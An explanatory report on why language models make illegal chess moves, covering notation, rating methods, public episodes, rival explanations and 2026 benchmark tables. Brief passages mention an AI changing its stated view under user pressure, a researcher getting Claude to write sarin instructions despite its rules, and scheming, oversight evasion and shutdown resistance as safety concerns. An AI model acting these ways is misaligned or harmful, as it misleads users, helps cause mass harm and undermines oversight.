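# Illegal moves and weak play by language models in chess and simple games

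## How a language model plays a board game

Large language models are the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. Their developers train them mostly on general text, but anyone can play chess with one by typing moves back and forth. Some models play legal and fairly strong chess, while others move pieces that are no longer on the board, or lose at tic-tac-toe. An illegal move is one that the rules forbid in the current position, as distinct from a legal but bad move. People often cite illegal moves by well-known chatbots as evidence that a language model cannot plan and has no world model, meaning an internal representation of a situation and its rules from which it could predict what follows. Others point to the models that play well, or to how testers worded the prompt. Judging these interpretations requires knowing what a model receives when it plays, what it has to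 work out, and how researchers score the outcome.

### Predicting the next token

A language model operates on tokens, which are words, pieces of words and punctuation marks. Given some text, it computes the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next. A surrounding program picks one of the more probable tokens, adds it to the end of the text and runs the model again. A few rounds of this loop produce a chess move, and a few hundred produce a page of prose. During training, developers run the model over an enormous body of text and adjust its parameters to raise the probability it assigns to the token that comes next in the text.

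A model with only this training, or a little more, is a completion model, which continues whatever text it receives. Further training to converse and follow instructions turns it into a chat model. A reasoning model has had still more training, which leads it to write out its working at length before it answers.

An ordinary chess program stores the position in memory, updates it after each move and generates the legal moves by fixed rules. A language model's procedure includes no stored board, and nothing in it blocks an illegal move. The model can write any move in any position, and only the probabilities differ. In *What Counts as Strategic Reasoning?*, a survey of recent chess research on humans and machines, Ciancarini and Pareschi (2026) point out that chess programs keep the position consistent by construction, whereas researchers have to test whether a language model can do so.

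### Game records and positions as text

Chess players write moves in algebraic notation. Letters from a to h name the columns of the board, and numbers from 1 to 8 name the rows. A capital letter stands for the piece (N for knight, B for bishop), pawn moves have no piece letter, and an x marks a capture. Nf3 means that a knight moves to f3. Portable Game Notation (PGN), which Steven Edwards devised in 1993, combines a list of moves with a header that gives the players' names, the date and the result. A game record is a list of a game's moves, usually in this format. The specification, *PGN-Standard*, bars illegal moves from the list, so well-formed records used to train a model can contain them only in comments.

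A game might begin 1.e4 e5 2.Nf3 Nc6 3.Bb5 d6 4.d4. The position at that point also fits on one line, in a format called FEN (Forsyth–Edwards Notation):

`r1bqkbnr/ppp2ppp/2np4/1B2p3/3PP3/5N2/PPP2PPP/RNBQK2R b KQkq d3 0 4`

A FEN holds the whole board state. The part before the first space lists the rows from the eighth down to the first, with capitals for White's pieces, small letters for Black's and digits for runs of empty squares. The b means Black is to move. KQkq lists the remaining castling rights, and d3 is the square White's pawn has just jumped over, which matters for en passant captures. The last two numbers give the number of half-moves since the last capture or pawn move and the current move number.

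A position can be calculated from the record of a game. *Causal Masking on Spatial Data* (2025) states formally that each legal sequence of moves from the start determines exactly one FEN. A FEN does not determine the sequence of moves, because many different games can reach the same position. It also omits the earlier positions of the game, so a player who has only the FEN cannot tell whether a move would cause a draw by threefold repetition.

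Some tests use UCI notation, which gives a move's starting square and destination, such as c6d4 instead of Nxd4. *ChessQA* (Wen, Tang and Anderson, 2025), a set of 3,500 chess questions for language models, uses UCI because the correct algebraic text for a move depends on the rest of the board. The PGN specification gives an example. When White has knights on c3 and g1 that can both go to e2, the writer must show which one moves, with Nce2 or Nge2. If a black bishop on b4 pins the c3 knight to its king, only the g1 knight can legally move there, and the correct text becomes Ne2. UCI removes that complication for a program that reads the answer, but a UCI move can still be illegal.

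### Three ways to make a model play

The simplest way to have a language model play a board game is to let it continue a game record. *Playing chess with large language models* (Carlini, 2023) did this with GPT-3.5-turbo-instruct, an OpenAI model that had some training to follow instructions but was used here to complete text. The prompt began with a PGN header for a drawn game between Garry Kasparov and Magnus Carlsen, with ratings of 2900 and 2800, followed by the first move, 1.e4. The model continued with e5. After White's next move, Carlini's program sent the record again with the new moves added, and it repeated this until the game ended. The model never received a picture or description of the board, so it had to predict each move from the list of earlier moves.

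A model playing this way produces likely text, which is usually decent chess because, Carlini guesses, most games posted online are good. But a likely move can also be a bad one. When Carlini began a record with 1.e4 e5 2.Ke2, a joke opening in which White walks the king into the open, the model replied Ke7, which is about as bad. Carlini's explanation is that people who play this opening are seldom serious and their opponents tend to reply with joke moves too.

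In a chat, a person or a test program asks the model for a move in ordinary language. The message may contain only the moves so far, or it may show the board as a FEN, a text diagram or an image. It may also include a legal-move list, which gives every move the rules permit, so that the model only has to choose one. In *LLM CHESS* (Kolasani, Saplin and colleagues, 2025), the test program opens a new conversation on every turn and offers the model three actions: request the current board, request the legal-move list, or make a move. The model does not receive the earlier moves of the game. It loses the game if it fails to make a move within ten exchanges or to give a valid action within three attempts in any one exchange. After an illegal move, the program sends an error message that includes the position as a FEN.

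The model's task in Carlini's set-up is almost the opposite of its task in this one. Carlini gives the model the moves and it has to work out the board, while here it can see the board but isn't given the moves. A report that a model "played chess" means little unless the reader knows which set-up was used.

Reasoning models play through the same kinds of messages, but their replies contain working followed by a final answer. The prompt can steer the working. In *Can Large Language Models Develop Strategic Reasoning?* (2025), it contains a FEN, a list of legal moves and instructions to assess the position, compare the main candidate moves and consider the opponent's likely response to each before answering. Each token the model writes becomes part of the text from which it predicts the next, so it can write down where the pieces stand, or a sequence of moves and replies, and use that later.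 A model that must answer at once has to do any such work within its internal computation. The working is only partial evidence of how the model reached its move, since, as Ciancarini and Pareschi warn, a fluent explanation may be wrong or may have little to do with how the model chose.

### Engines and Elo ratings

An engine is a program built to play a game. The best known for chess is Stockfish, which searches through many possible continuations and uses a small neural network to evaluate the positions it reaches. Researchers use engines as opponents for language models and also as judges of single moves. Stockfish expresses its verdict in centipawns, hundredths of a pawn, and a standard formula from the chess site Lichess converts this into a percentage chance of winning:

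`win% = 100 / (1 + e^(−0.00368 × centipawns))`

A player has a 50% chance of winning from a level position and about a 25% chance when behind by 300 centipawns, roughly a knight. Kolasani and colleagues follow Lichess in calling a move an inaccuracy if it lowers the player's chance by at least 10 percentage points, a mistake if by at least 20, and a blunder if by at least 30. These labels apply only to legal moves, because an illegal move leads to no position that an engine could evaluate. Researchers therefore have to count illegal moves separately.

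Playing strength over whole games usually appears as an Elo rating, after the physicist and chess master Arpad Elo. The system rests on a formula for the expected score of a player with rating R against an opponent with rating R′, where a win counts 1, a draw one half and a loss 0:

`E = 1 / (1 + 10^((R′ − R) / 400))`

Equal ratings give an expected score of 0.5. An advantage of 100 points gives 0.64, one of 200 points 0.76 and one of 400 points 0.91. To rate a language model, Kolasani and colleagues had it play an engine at several skill levels, treated the engine's ratings as fixed, and found the rating at which the model's total expected score equals its total actual score. A model that scored 76% against a level rated 250 would be rated about 450. They then add 35 points because their models always play Black, which moves second. In the games against the engine they also counted errors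 such as time-outs, so the rating partly reflects failures unrelated to chess.

The formula uses only the difference between two ratings, so its predictions would stay the same if every player in a group gained 500 points. A rating therefore has meaning only within the pool of players whose results produced it, and Lichess tells its users in *Chess rating systems* that they cannot compare ratings directly between servers. The median rating on Lichess is close to 1500, while Kolasani and colleagues give the average on Chess.com, another large site, as 611. The two sites also calculate ratings differently. Lichess uses Glicko-2 and Chess.com uses Glicko-1, both successors to Elo's method, though papers often call the resulting ratings Elo.

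Even on one site, a player's rating can depend heavily on the pool of opponents. Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024), in *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, entered a neural network trained on chess positions in fast games on Lichess, where it earned a rating of 2895 against humans and 2299 against other programs. Between two players in the same pool, a gap of 596 points would give the stronger one an expected score of about 97%. Ruoss and colleagues offer three possible reasons for the gap, but did not settle which is right: humans tend to resign lost positions, so the network does not have to finish those games; most humans seldom play against programs, so the two rating scales may have diverged; and programs may exploit the network's occasional tactical errors more effectively.

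### Four abilities behind one move

Consider Black's next move in two games that begin alike.

- First game: 1.e4 e5 2.Nf3 Nc6 3.Bb5 a6 4.Ba4 Nf6 5.d4
- Second game: 1.e4 e5 2.Nf3 Nc6 3.Bb5 d6 4.d4

In both games, Black has a knight on c6 and White has just moved a pawn to d4, a knight's move away. In the first game, Nxd4 is legal. White's bishop on a4 is on the same diagonal as Black's king on e8, but Black's pawn on d7 shields the king. In the second game, that pawn is on d6, so only the knight stands between White's bishop on b5 and the king. The knight is therefore pinned, because the international chess federation's Laws of Chess (FIDE, 2022) forbid any move that exposes one's own king to check. Black has 28 legal moves in this position, none of them with that knight. If Black plays 4...Bd7, the bishop shields the king, and after a quiet reply such as 5.Nc3 the knight can legally capture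 the pawn.

The move is written the same way throughout, as Nxd4 in algebraic notation or c6d4 in UCI. A player who knows only which moves usually follow d4 will miss the difference.

Suppose a model answers Nxd4 in the second game. The error may be in its state tracking, the work of deriving the current board state from the moves so far. If the model has lost track of 3...d6 and still places the pawn on d7, the capture is legal on the board it has derived. Or the model may have the correct board but make an error in deriving which moves are legal, for example by applying the rule for how a knight moves without accounting for the pin. This second task requires checking whether the king would be safe after the move, but not judging whether the move is good.

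That judgement depends on look-ahead, which means choosing a move by considering the replies and positions that would follow. In the first game, Black may take on d4, but White can then recapture with the knight or take the undefended pawn on e5. A player with look-ahead compares these outcomes before deciding. A player who fails to do so can lose material or the game without breaking any rule.

A more trivial failure is an answer in the wrong format. The model may put its move inside a paragraph that the test program cannot read, or use a notation the program does not accept. Carlini met a borderline case when an opponent castled kingside, which PGN writes as O-O. Because the prompt did not end with a space, the model continued the record with -O, which turned the opponent's move into O-O-O, or queenside castling. Carlini fixed this by adding the space.

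Researchers can separate these abilities by changing what they give the model. A FEN removes the need to track the state of the game, and adding a list of legal moves removes the need to work out which moves are legal. *ChessArena* (2025) includes a task in which the model gets a FEN and a square and must identify the piece there and its legal moves. This tests whether the model can read a position and knows the rules, without requiring it to follow a game. Wen and colleagues test state tracking by giving the model a starting position and one to fifteen moves and having it write the resulting FEN. Other questions in their set ask for all the legal moves in a position or the best move in a short puzzle. The puzzles come closest to testing look-ahead, but they score only the first move of the solution, and a model can find that move because the pattern is familiar. For this reason, Ciancarini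 and Pareschi did not count strong moves alone as evidence of look-ahead when they classified studies.

The result of a whole game may not show why a model lost. In the test by Kolasani and colleagues, a model can run out of attempts by repeatedly proposing illegal moves or by repeatedly sending unreadable replies, and the test counts both losses as failures to follow instructions. The researchers also record separate averages for illegal moves and invalid actions, which show more clearly what went wrong.

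### Probes and interventions

All these tests evaluate a model by what it writes. Two other methods examine its activations, the numbers it computes internally while processing text.

A probe is a small classifier that researchers train to read a property, such as which piece stands on d7, from a model's activations. If the probe succeeds on games outside its training data, the activations contain that information, though the model may not use it.

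An intervention is an edit researchers make to the model's activations to see whether its output changes as they predicted. For example, they might change the activations that encode a pawn on d7 to encode an empty square, then check whether the model gives Nxd4 a lower probability.

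## The failures that drew attention and what people concluded from them

### Four public episodes

OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and by the following February people were making it play chess for fun. In one game that spread on Twitter, a Reddit user pitted it against Stockfish, and ChatGPT "went on a cheating spree before losing" (Kotaku Australia, 2023). The user attributed this to the chatbot having too little context on chess to know the state of the board.

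Levy Rozman, an International Master who runs the YouTube channel GothamChess, took up the joke in the same weeks. Fischer (2023), in *Surprising*, reported on 14 February that Rozman had presented a game ChatGPT "allegedly" played against Stockfish. In a later video, transcribed in GoTranscript's *AI Chess Showdown*, Rozman called ChatGPT's first attempt a catastrophe and compared it to playing a three-year-old relative who bends all the rules. IO+'s *ChatGPT is great, just not at chess* describes a game against Rozman in which ChatGPT captured its own bishop by castling illegally, added new pieces to the board and moved Rozman's pieces in the endgame. When Rozman asked for a different move, the replacement was usually illegal too.

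In June 2025 Robert Caruso, an engineer at the software company Citrix, had ChatGPT, running GPT-4o, play the beginner level of Video Chess, a 1979 cartridge for the Atari 2600. The program fits in 4 kilobytes and, by Caruso's account, calculates only one or two moves ahead. In Caruso's description, quoted in PC Gamer's *ChatGPT got 'absolutely wrecked' at chess by the 48-year-old Atari VCS*, ChatGPT confused rooks with bishops, missed simple pawn attacks and repeatedly lost track of where pieces stood. Its messages attributed the errors to the Atari's abstract icons, but it did no better after Caruso switched to chess notation. For 90 minutes Caruso stopped it from making awful moves and corrected its account of the board several times a turn, until it conceded. Caruso added that some of its advice was solid when it had the position right, though even then it sometimes tried to move captured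 pieces. Microsoft's Copilot lost to the same cartridge soon afterwards, according to Hong's *An Atari game from 1979 “wrecked” ChatGPT in chess*, an article for IBM's newsletter.

Magnus Carlsen, the world's top-rated player, posted screenshots of a win over ChatGPT on 10 July 2025. He won in 53 moves without losing a piece, and ChatGPT resigned after losing all its pawns (Ngo, 2025, *Magnus Carlsen, world’s number one chess player, defeats ChatGPT in chess match*). In fairly kind feedback quoted by Firstpost, Carlsen praised ChatGPT's opening and an interesting piece sacrifice that it then failed to follow up.

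The most recent episode is an advertisement made with OpenAI, which the footballer Lionel Messi posted on 21 October 2026. In the video, Messi asks ChatGPT for a chess opening to suit his style, and it suggests the "Goat Horns", 1.e4 a6 2.d4 c6, with Messi as Black. Both of Black's moves are legal but do little for Black's position, and Mint's *When Lionel Messi asked ChatGPT to teach him a chess opening* (2026) cites Chess.com's view that top players would be unlikely to approve. Viewers also noticed that the black king and queen stood on each other's starting squares. The Italian news agency report *Messi ha chiesto a ChatGPT di insegnargli gli scacchi* (2026) says nobody can tell whether the AI system or the filmmakers were at fault, so the error may not be a language model's.

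### What nobody controlled

These games were played for entertainment, not as experiments. OpenAI has replaced the model behind ChatGPT many times, so a game from February 2023 is weak evidence about the ChatGPT of 2025, and weaker still about that of 2026. The model's input also varied, even within one match. Caruso began by giving it a board layout and the Atari's icons, then changed to notation. Caruso also kept vetoing moves and correcting the model's mistakes about the position, so the moves played against the Atari partly reflected Caruso's own judgment.

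Rozman's games have a different problem, which is that play continued after illegal moves, leaving a game record unlike almost anything in a model's training text. Evangelos Kanoulas, a computer scientist at the University of Amsterdam, told IO+ that an illegal move by the human player could disrupt the model's predictions in the same way and lead to "something strange". Counting every illegal move in such a game would therefore overstate how often the model goes wrong in a normal position, so the first illegal move is more informative than the total.

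Another reason Carlsen's win is weak evidence is that nearly everyone loses to him. ChatGPT also wrote in its closing message that a "win condition" had been met and that it was resigning "as agreed", so they seem to have been playing under terms set in advance.

To find out what caused the errors, a tester would have to compare how the same model plays the same positions with different prompts, or with the board shown and then hidden. None of these episodes included such a comparison, so they establish only that widely used chatbots sometimes made illegal moves, which people have been free to explain in quite different ways.

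### Illegal moves as a sign of a missing world model

The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus gave the fullest version of this explanation in June 2025, in *Generative AI's crippling and widespread failure to induce robust models*. He defines world models as "persistent, stable, updatable" internal representations of some set of entities. Examples include a database and the stored board of an ordinary chess program, such as the one Alan Turing designed in the late 1940s. Language models have no such component built in, and Marcus claims that they do not acquire one in training either.

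The argument rests on how play changes during a game. Opening moves are so common in books and databases that a model can reproduce them "by statistics alone", without representing the board. Only 20 positions are possible after White's first move, but billions are possible by the middle of a game, and a model can have memorized only a few of them. A model that represented the board could carry on in these unfamiliar positions. Instead, Marcus writes, language models' moves get worse and some become illegal.

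Marcus then argues that the problem is not ignorance of the rules. ChatGPT correctly answered that a queen cannot jump over a knight, and explained why, but tried to make that move in a game that a reader sent to Marcus. At Marcus's request, the French computer scientist Mathieu Acher tested o3, a newer OpenAI reasoning model, which played illegal moves after four moves in one game and six in another. Marcus (2025), in *GPT-5*, reports that Acher found the same problem in OpenAI's next major model that August. Marcus reasons that if a model cannot acquire a stable representation of chess, which has fixed rules and an enormous published literature, it is unlikely to have one of anything less tidy.

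In *LLMs aren't world models*, the pseudonymous programmer yosefk (2025) tried a simple test of the same idea. yosefk played deliberately weak moves, which would be rare in a model's training data. Around move 10, the model tried to move a knight that did not exist. When yosefk repeated the exercise in August 2025, presumably with a newer model, it lost track of the board by move 9. yosefk expects such failures because training rewards a model for predicting the text of chess games, and yosefk thinks that knowing where the pieces are would help with that "very marginally, if at all". This is the weakest step in the argument, since the pinned knight in the last section shows how the same text can be legal in one game and illegal in a similar one. Researchers can measure how much a correct board improves prediction.

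*Frontier LLMs Fail to Maintain an Internal Model* (jonathan, 2026), posted on a York University website in Toronto on 28 July 2026, argues that language models should do well at chess because it is a limited domain with vast training data, yet they still fall short of a competent human. The evidence comes from ChessBench, a public benchmark on which the best models still made some illegal moves that summer. A six-page companion text, *ChessBench* (2026), which names Anthropic's chatbot Claude as its author, argues that the real failure is losing track of the board and that weak play is only a consequence. Its main evidence is that one model's share of legal moves rose from 8% to 73% when the testers supplied a list of legal moves.

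That result does not support so strong a conclusion. A model can copy a move from a list without knowing where the pieces are, so the improvement does not show whether it had lacked the board state or only the ability to derive legal moves from it. The text admits this in one place, but its closing summary says the result confirms the diagnosis. It is also odd, on this account, that 27% of the moves were still illegal when the prompt listed every legal move. The text's origin is another reason for some caution, because Claude at first disputed jonathan's thesis and changed its position under repeated pressure. Jonathan then published Claude's later statement that the evidence had been "constant throughout", but Claude's agreement is not evidence beyond the benchmark figures.

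Marcus's examples leave a similar gap. In the o3 game that the essay describes, White's pawn captured a knight even though Black's queen was pinning that pawn to the white king. The model could have tracked the board correctly and overlooked the pin. The queen's jump over a knight is stronger evidence that the model lost track of the board, but it may instead have misapplied the rule for how queens move.

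Whether a language model has a world model also depends on the definition. Marcus wants something like a physics engine, with separate, lasting entries for particular entities and their properties. In a footnote, he contrasts this with a looser definition from Google DeepMind, which counts any function that predicts the next state from the current state and an action. Marcus doubts that such functions would suffice for general intelligence, but concedes that perhaps any sort of model would count if "state" is read broadly enough. He also accepts one "solid result", a network that seemed to keep track of the board in Othello. Finding a board in a chess model's activations might therefore refute the claim that it has no representation of the game without refuting Marcus's claim about stable and reliable world models.

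### Illegal moves as a product of training and prompting

The rival explanation began with people who changed the prompt. In the 2023 post *Chess as a case study in hidden capabilities in ChatGPT*, the author played against the GPT-3.5 version of ChatGPT both in ordinary conversation and with a prompt that cast the model as a grandmaster, gave it the full game record before each move and asked for only the next move.

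In conversation, the model could no longer produce a legal move by move 8 of a game against the author, or by move 14 against the lowest level of Stockfish on Lichess. With the special prompt, it checkmated the author on move 19, after an opening so bizarre that memorised games could hardly have helped, and the same level of Stockfish on move 22. The author estimated its strength at about 1000 Elo and found its play consistently legal for the first 20 to 30 moves. The post draws the strong conclusion that ChatGPT had "fully internalized the rules of chess".

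The argument assumes that if a model plays legally in an unfamiliar position even once, in a way that luck and memory can't explain, it has some ability to do so, and failures under another prompt don't show otherwise. The author guesses that a complete game record works better because it resembles the chess text in the training data, which is seldom split across the turns of a conversation. On this view, the people who filmed ChatGPT's blunders had asked it to play in a format that suited it badly.

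ChatGPT still made errors with the special prompt. Against the second level of Stockfish, it was ahead by two queens and a rook when it tried to capture its own queen on move 33. Against the third level, it tried to move a rook through its own pawn on move 20. The author argues that the model was playing blindfold, with only the moves to go on, and that a person with a thousand hours of chess experience would not do much better over 30 moves. That is a fair reply to comparisons of a model working from a game record with a human looking at a board, but it does not justify the word "fully". The sample was only four games with the prompt and two without, and the author describes the engine ratings behind the Elo estimate as very approximate.

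One reader of the post had GPT-3.5 keep a FEN, a written description of the position, as it played. The model got the FEN wrong from the start and made its first illegal move on move 7, though such a description would help a human who had to work from a list of moves. Another commenter took the failure as a sign that the model had to learn each format separately and transferred little between them. The post and its comments therefore suggest that the ability exists but is narrow, at least in that model.

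Carlini found in 2023 that GPT-3.5-turbo-instruct could win chess games, while GPT-4, a chat model, could not finish one without a few illegal moves. This is evidence against the idea that any model that predicts the next token will inevitably make illegal moves, though it doesn't reveal a hidden ability in GPT-4, since the two are different models. Kanoulas had already taken a similar view at the time of the Rozman videos, telling IO+ that ChatGPT did not know the rules of chess but might learn to play legally or even well. Steven Abreu, a researcher at the University of Groningen, also thought this and suggested further training on chess games or on human feedback.

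Marcus's disagreement with the 2023 post is partly over words. He says that ChatGPT can approximate chess but cannot play it reliably, and the post describes a model that breaks down after 30 moves, so the two hardly conflict on that point. They differ on what 20 legal moves in a strange position imply. The post concludes that the model has a representation of the board that eventually fails, while Marcus concludes from the eventual failure that it never had a proper one.

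### Chess as evidence about chess

Other people thought both camps were taking the game too seriously. Hong subtitled the IBM article on the Atari match "Here's why it doesn't really matter". The article relies mainly on Chris Hay, an engineer at IBM, who says that "chess is a search problem", meaning that a player has to look through a tree of possible moves and replies. The Atari cartridge does this crudely, while a language model has another purpose, so on this view losing to the cartridge reveals little about the model. Hay thinks ChatGPT could probably win if allowed to write code and keep notes on the game.

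The same caution applies to success. Stockfish can beat any human at chess but can do nothing else. IBM's *Tech leaders eye world models as link to smarter AI* covers a conference where Yann LeCun, Meta's former chief AI scientist, made the general point. He said people once regarded chess and Go as uniquely human achievements, yet both turned out to be relatively easy for machines, while no machine could match a house cat's planning. If a task's difficulty for people is a poor guide to its difficulty for machines, neither a lost game nor a brilliant one is strong evidence of what else a system can do.

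Even among people, chess skill is only a modest guide to other abilities. An earlier stage of the York analysis called chess ratings a poor proxy for general intelligence, but *ChessBench* withdraws that argument. The study cited for it, by Burgoyne and colleagues in 2016, actually found positive correlations between chess skill and cognitive ability, averaging about 0.24 and falling to between 0.11 and 0.14 among ranked adults. The withdrawal may go too far, because a correlation of 0.24 means that one measure accounts for only about 6% of the variation in the other. The correlations also come from people, and a language model might combine abilities in proportions that no person does.

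In remarks quoted by PC Gamer, Caruso answered the claim that chess is beside the point by asking whether ChatGPT's failure to retain a basic board state from one turn to the next is really different from forgetting other crucial context in a conversation. The comparison seems right as far as it goes. Keeping track of a changing situation is a general requirement, and chess is a convenient way to test it because the rules determine the correct position after every move. However, more chess games can't show whether a model that loses track of a bishop will also lose track of a customer's order.

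Hay's explanation gives the Atari match more significance than the headline does. Hay says that language models rely on learned correlations between words, not on rules or planning, and that this is also why they are sometimes bad at addition and tic-tac-toe. If so, the match would be important evidence of a general inability. To argue consistently that chess shows little about language models, one has to attribute the failure to something particular to chess or to the way people ask for moves.

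### From "cannot play" to "cannot be dangerous"

Some people go further and treat bad chess as a reason not to worry about AI. Their full argument would run roughly as follows.

1. Language models make illegal moves and lose at simple games.
2. They do so because they have no world model and no look-ahead.
3. A system that lacks these in a game with fixed, well-known rules cannot plan in the less orderly world outside it.
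4. An AI system could be dangerous only if it could plan, over long periods and against people trying to stop it.
5. Therefore language models cannot be dangerous.

Few people have defended the whole chain of argument in print, though yosefk comes closest. He or she predicts that language models will "never" manage large code bases autonomously, because they would need a model of the program and "don't even learn to track chess pieces". This covers the argument from the first premise to the third. yosefk also says that the limits of language models should make "AI risk" people happy, but then dismisses AI risk as "its own hilarity best left to another time". The essay comes near the conclusion but never derives it. yosefk also expects a machine learning breakthrough around world models, after which the argument would no longer apply to new systems.

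Press coverage of the Atari match tended not to draw conclusions about safety. Time Extension (2025) made a joke at technology companies' expense by contrasting ChatGPT's defeat with their talk of AI overtaking humanity. Boing Boing concluded that ChatGPT is not smart and "doesn't know anything". A reader could easily take an argument about safety from these remarks, though neither outlet made one.

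The later premises have serious defenders whose arguments don't start from games. In Communications of the ACM, the computer scientist Subbarao Kambhampati argues that training a language model further on planning problems only turns planning into approximate retrieval from memory. Brookings cites a March 2025 report by a professional association of AI researchers, in which 76% of 475 respondents thought that scaling up current approaches was unlikely or very unlikely to produce general intelligence. The report listed difficulty with long-term planning among the limitations. LeCun also accepts the conclusion. In TechSpot's *Meta's AI chief Yann LeCun calls AI apocalypse fears "complete B.S."*, he says that language models lack persistent memory, reasoning and planning, and rejects the idea that AI will become smart enough to threaten humanity. An argument from bad chess would fit poorly with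 his view that chess is easy for machines.

In *Not a Mastermind*, Wee applies the same thought to scheming, or covert plotting by an AI against the people who run it. Wee argues that scheming requires planning, and is not persuaded by the published evidence that language models plan, such as their choosing a rhyme before writing the line that leads to it. *LLMs are not going to destroy the human race* argues instead that fears of catastrophe concern artificial general intelligence, which language models are not, and neither argument relies on illegal moves.

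Many people who worry about AI would accept a weaker form of the fourth premise, limited to current systems. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) reports that, according to the 2026 International AI Safety Report, today's systems cannot cause humanity to lose control. To do so, AI would have to become much better at long-term autonomous planning, evading oversight and resisting shutdown, among other things. Concluding that AI "cannot be dangerous" requires the further assumption that later models will have the same limits, which a list of illegal moves by past models does not establish. The Axios article also mentions recent cases of AI agents acting autonomously and maliciously.

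Marcus accepts something close to the first three premises and draws nearly the opposite conclusion. Marcus writes that the lack of world models matters "crucially, for AI safety", because a system without them cannot reliably follow its own instructions. The essay's example is a researcher who got Claude to produce page after page on making sarin, a nerve agent, although its instructions forbade help with chemical weapons. In *Why ChatGPT can’t be trusted with breaking news*, Marcus also calls the idea of plotting military strategy with language models laughable, and an article in Communications of the ACM says that Marcus would not entrust "global infrastructure or the future of humanity" to such a system. The Star's *Generative AI's most prominent sceptic doubles down* (2025) reports that Marcus sat beside OpenAI's chief executive at a US Senate hearing in 2023 and urged politicians to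 consider regulation.

The fourth premise is therefore false under an ordinary meaning of "dangerous". A system in charge of something important can do harm because it loses track of its situation, and a system can give a malicious user instructions without having any plan of its own. At most, the argument would rule out one kind of danger, an AI system that pursues its own aims against human opposition. Anyone who cites chess as reassurance should say which kind of danger they mean.

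### Questions that divide the explanations

The public episodes fit all three accounts, so choosing between them requires other evidence. Several of the disagreements are about questions that researchers can investigate.

- How often do current models make illegal moves, and does the rate fall as models improve? Marcus and the York post treat the failure as built into the technology. Persistently high rates would support them, and a steep decline without any added board would not.
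- When a model makes an illegal move, has it lost the board state, misapplied a rule or merely written its answer badly? Only the first is direct evidence of a missing board.
- Do models that play well from game records represent the board in their activations, and do they use that representation to choose moves? yosefk expects training on move prediction to produce little of the kind, whereas the 2023 post infers it from legal play in strange positions.
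- Do any of these models look ahead, or do they recognise good moves by familiarity? A model could have a perfect board and still not plan.
- Do models that fail at games also fail at other tasks that require planning? Hay's defence of ChatGPT and yosefk's prediction about large code bases give opposite answers, and the third premise depends on which of them is right.

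## How often current models break the rules of chess, and how well they play

Early measurements supported the critics. In 2023, GPT-4 could not finish a game against Carlini without making a few illegal moves. In a March 2024 test of 1,000 chess puzzles, each supplied as a FEN, GPT-4 gave illegal answers to 18%, Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus to 46%, and Mixtral, an open model, to 83%. Newer models make far fewer illegal moves and play much better, but it is hard to say how much better because two tests of the same model can produce ratings a thousand points apart.

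### From illegal moves to spoiled games

Testers count illegal moves either per move or per game, and the two figures can give very different impressions of the same player. Suppose a model has the same chance p of making an illegal move on every turn, whatever happened on earlier turns. The chance of at least one illegal move in n turns is then:

`1 − (1 − p)^n`

A model that makes an illegal move on 1% of its turns will make at least one in 33% of games over 40 turns. At a rate of 0.1%, this happens in 4% of games, and at 5%, in 87%.

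The share of games a model loses through illegal moves also depends on the penalty. If the first illegal move loses the game, a model with a 1% error rate loses a third of its games that way. If only the second illegal move loses the game, the same model loses about 6% that way.

Real errors are probably not spread so evenly. A model that has misread a position may make several illegal moves in a row, and illegal moves may be more common in a crowded middlegame than in a familiar opening. For a given error rate, clustering reduces the share of spoiled games and longer games increase it, so the formula gives only a rough conversion.

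ChessBench is the benchmark behind the York University posts. According to jonathan, its maker is Benjamin Brumfield, a machine learning engineer. The benchmark's "coherence" score is the fraction of legal moves multiplied by the fraction of games with no illegal move. In July 2026 OpenAI's GPT-5.4 led with 0.915, followed by GPT-5.5 with 0.890, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro with 0.810, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 with 0.764 and o3 with 0.716.

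Neither fraction can exceed 1, so GPT-5.4's score of 0.915 means that at most 8.5% of its games contained an illegal move. The limit is 19% for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 28% for o3. Assuming 40 turns per game and a constant error rate, these limits correspond to illegal moves on about 0.2%, 0.5% and 0.8% of turns.

The error rate implied by the scores fell by about three quarters between OpenAI's o3, released in April 2025, and GPT-5.4, released in March 2026. This fits poorly with the companion text, *ChessBench*, which describes coherence as "broken even in frontier models" and says that it does not improve with capability as accuracy roughly does. The text also attributes two different models' results to the "best model". The rating of 1149 belongs to Gemini 3.1 Pro, while GPT-5.4 is the model that spoils up to 8.5% of its games.

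The text asserts, without citing data on human players, that anyone who has learned the rules has a coherence of about 1. People do make illegal moves, and the international federation's rules penalize them. Still, a competent adult looking at a board would surely break the rules in far fewer than one game in ten.

### Legal moves since 2022

The longest series of results from a single test is *LLMs ranked by Lichess Classical rating*, a public leaderboard that by November 2026 had 136 entries for language models, some of them the same model at different settings. On every turn, the test program sends the model the position as a FEN and as a text diagram, the moves so far, and the model's own earlier working, but no list of legal moves. After an illegal move the model gets one retry, and a second illegal move forfeits the game. The legality figure counts only first attempts.

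In the selection below, "high" and "medium" refer to reasoning effort, a setting that controls how much working a model writes before it answers. The figures for spoiled games are calculated from each legality rate using the formula above, not observed.

| Model | Released | Games | Legal at first attempt | Estimated 40-move games with an illegal move | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo | Nov 2022 | 299 | 47.8% | nearly all | −500 |
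| GPT-4 | Mar 2023 | 204 | 86.9% | nearly all | 6 |
| GPT-3.5-turbo-instruct | Sep 2023 | 118 | 99.6% | 15% | 1643 |
| GPT-4o | Nov 2024 | 211 | 83.5% | nearly all | −53 |
| o1 | Dec 2024 | 83 | 92.9% | 95% | 148 |
| o3 | Apr 2025 | 27 | 99.2% | 27% | 1334 |
| Gemini 3 Pro (high) | Nov 2025 | 51 | 99.7% | 11% | 1963 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (high) | Feb 2026 | 18 | 99.7% | 11% | 2178 |
| GPT-5.5 (high) | Apr 2026 | 38 | 97.2% | 68% | 378 |
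| GPT-6 Astra (high) | Sep 2026 | 61 | 99.5% | 18% | 1996 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 (high) | Nov 2026 | 11 | 98.2% | 52% | 1867 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon (medium) | Nov 2026 | 13 | 99.8% | 8% | 2243 |

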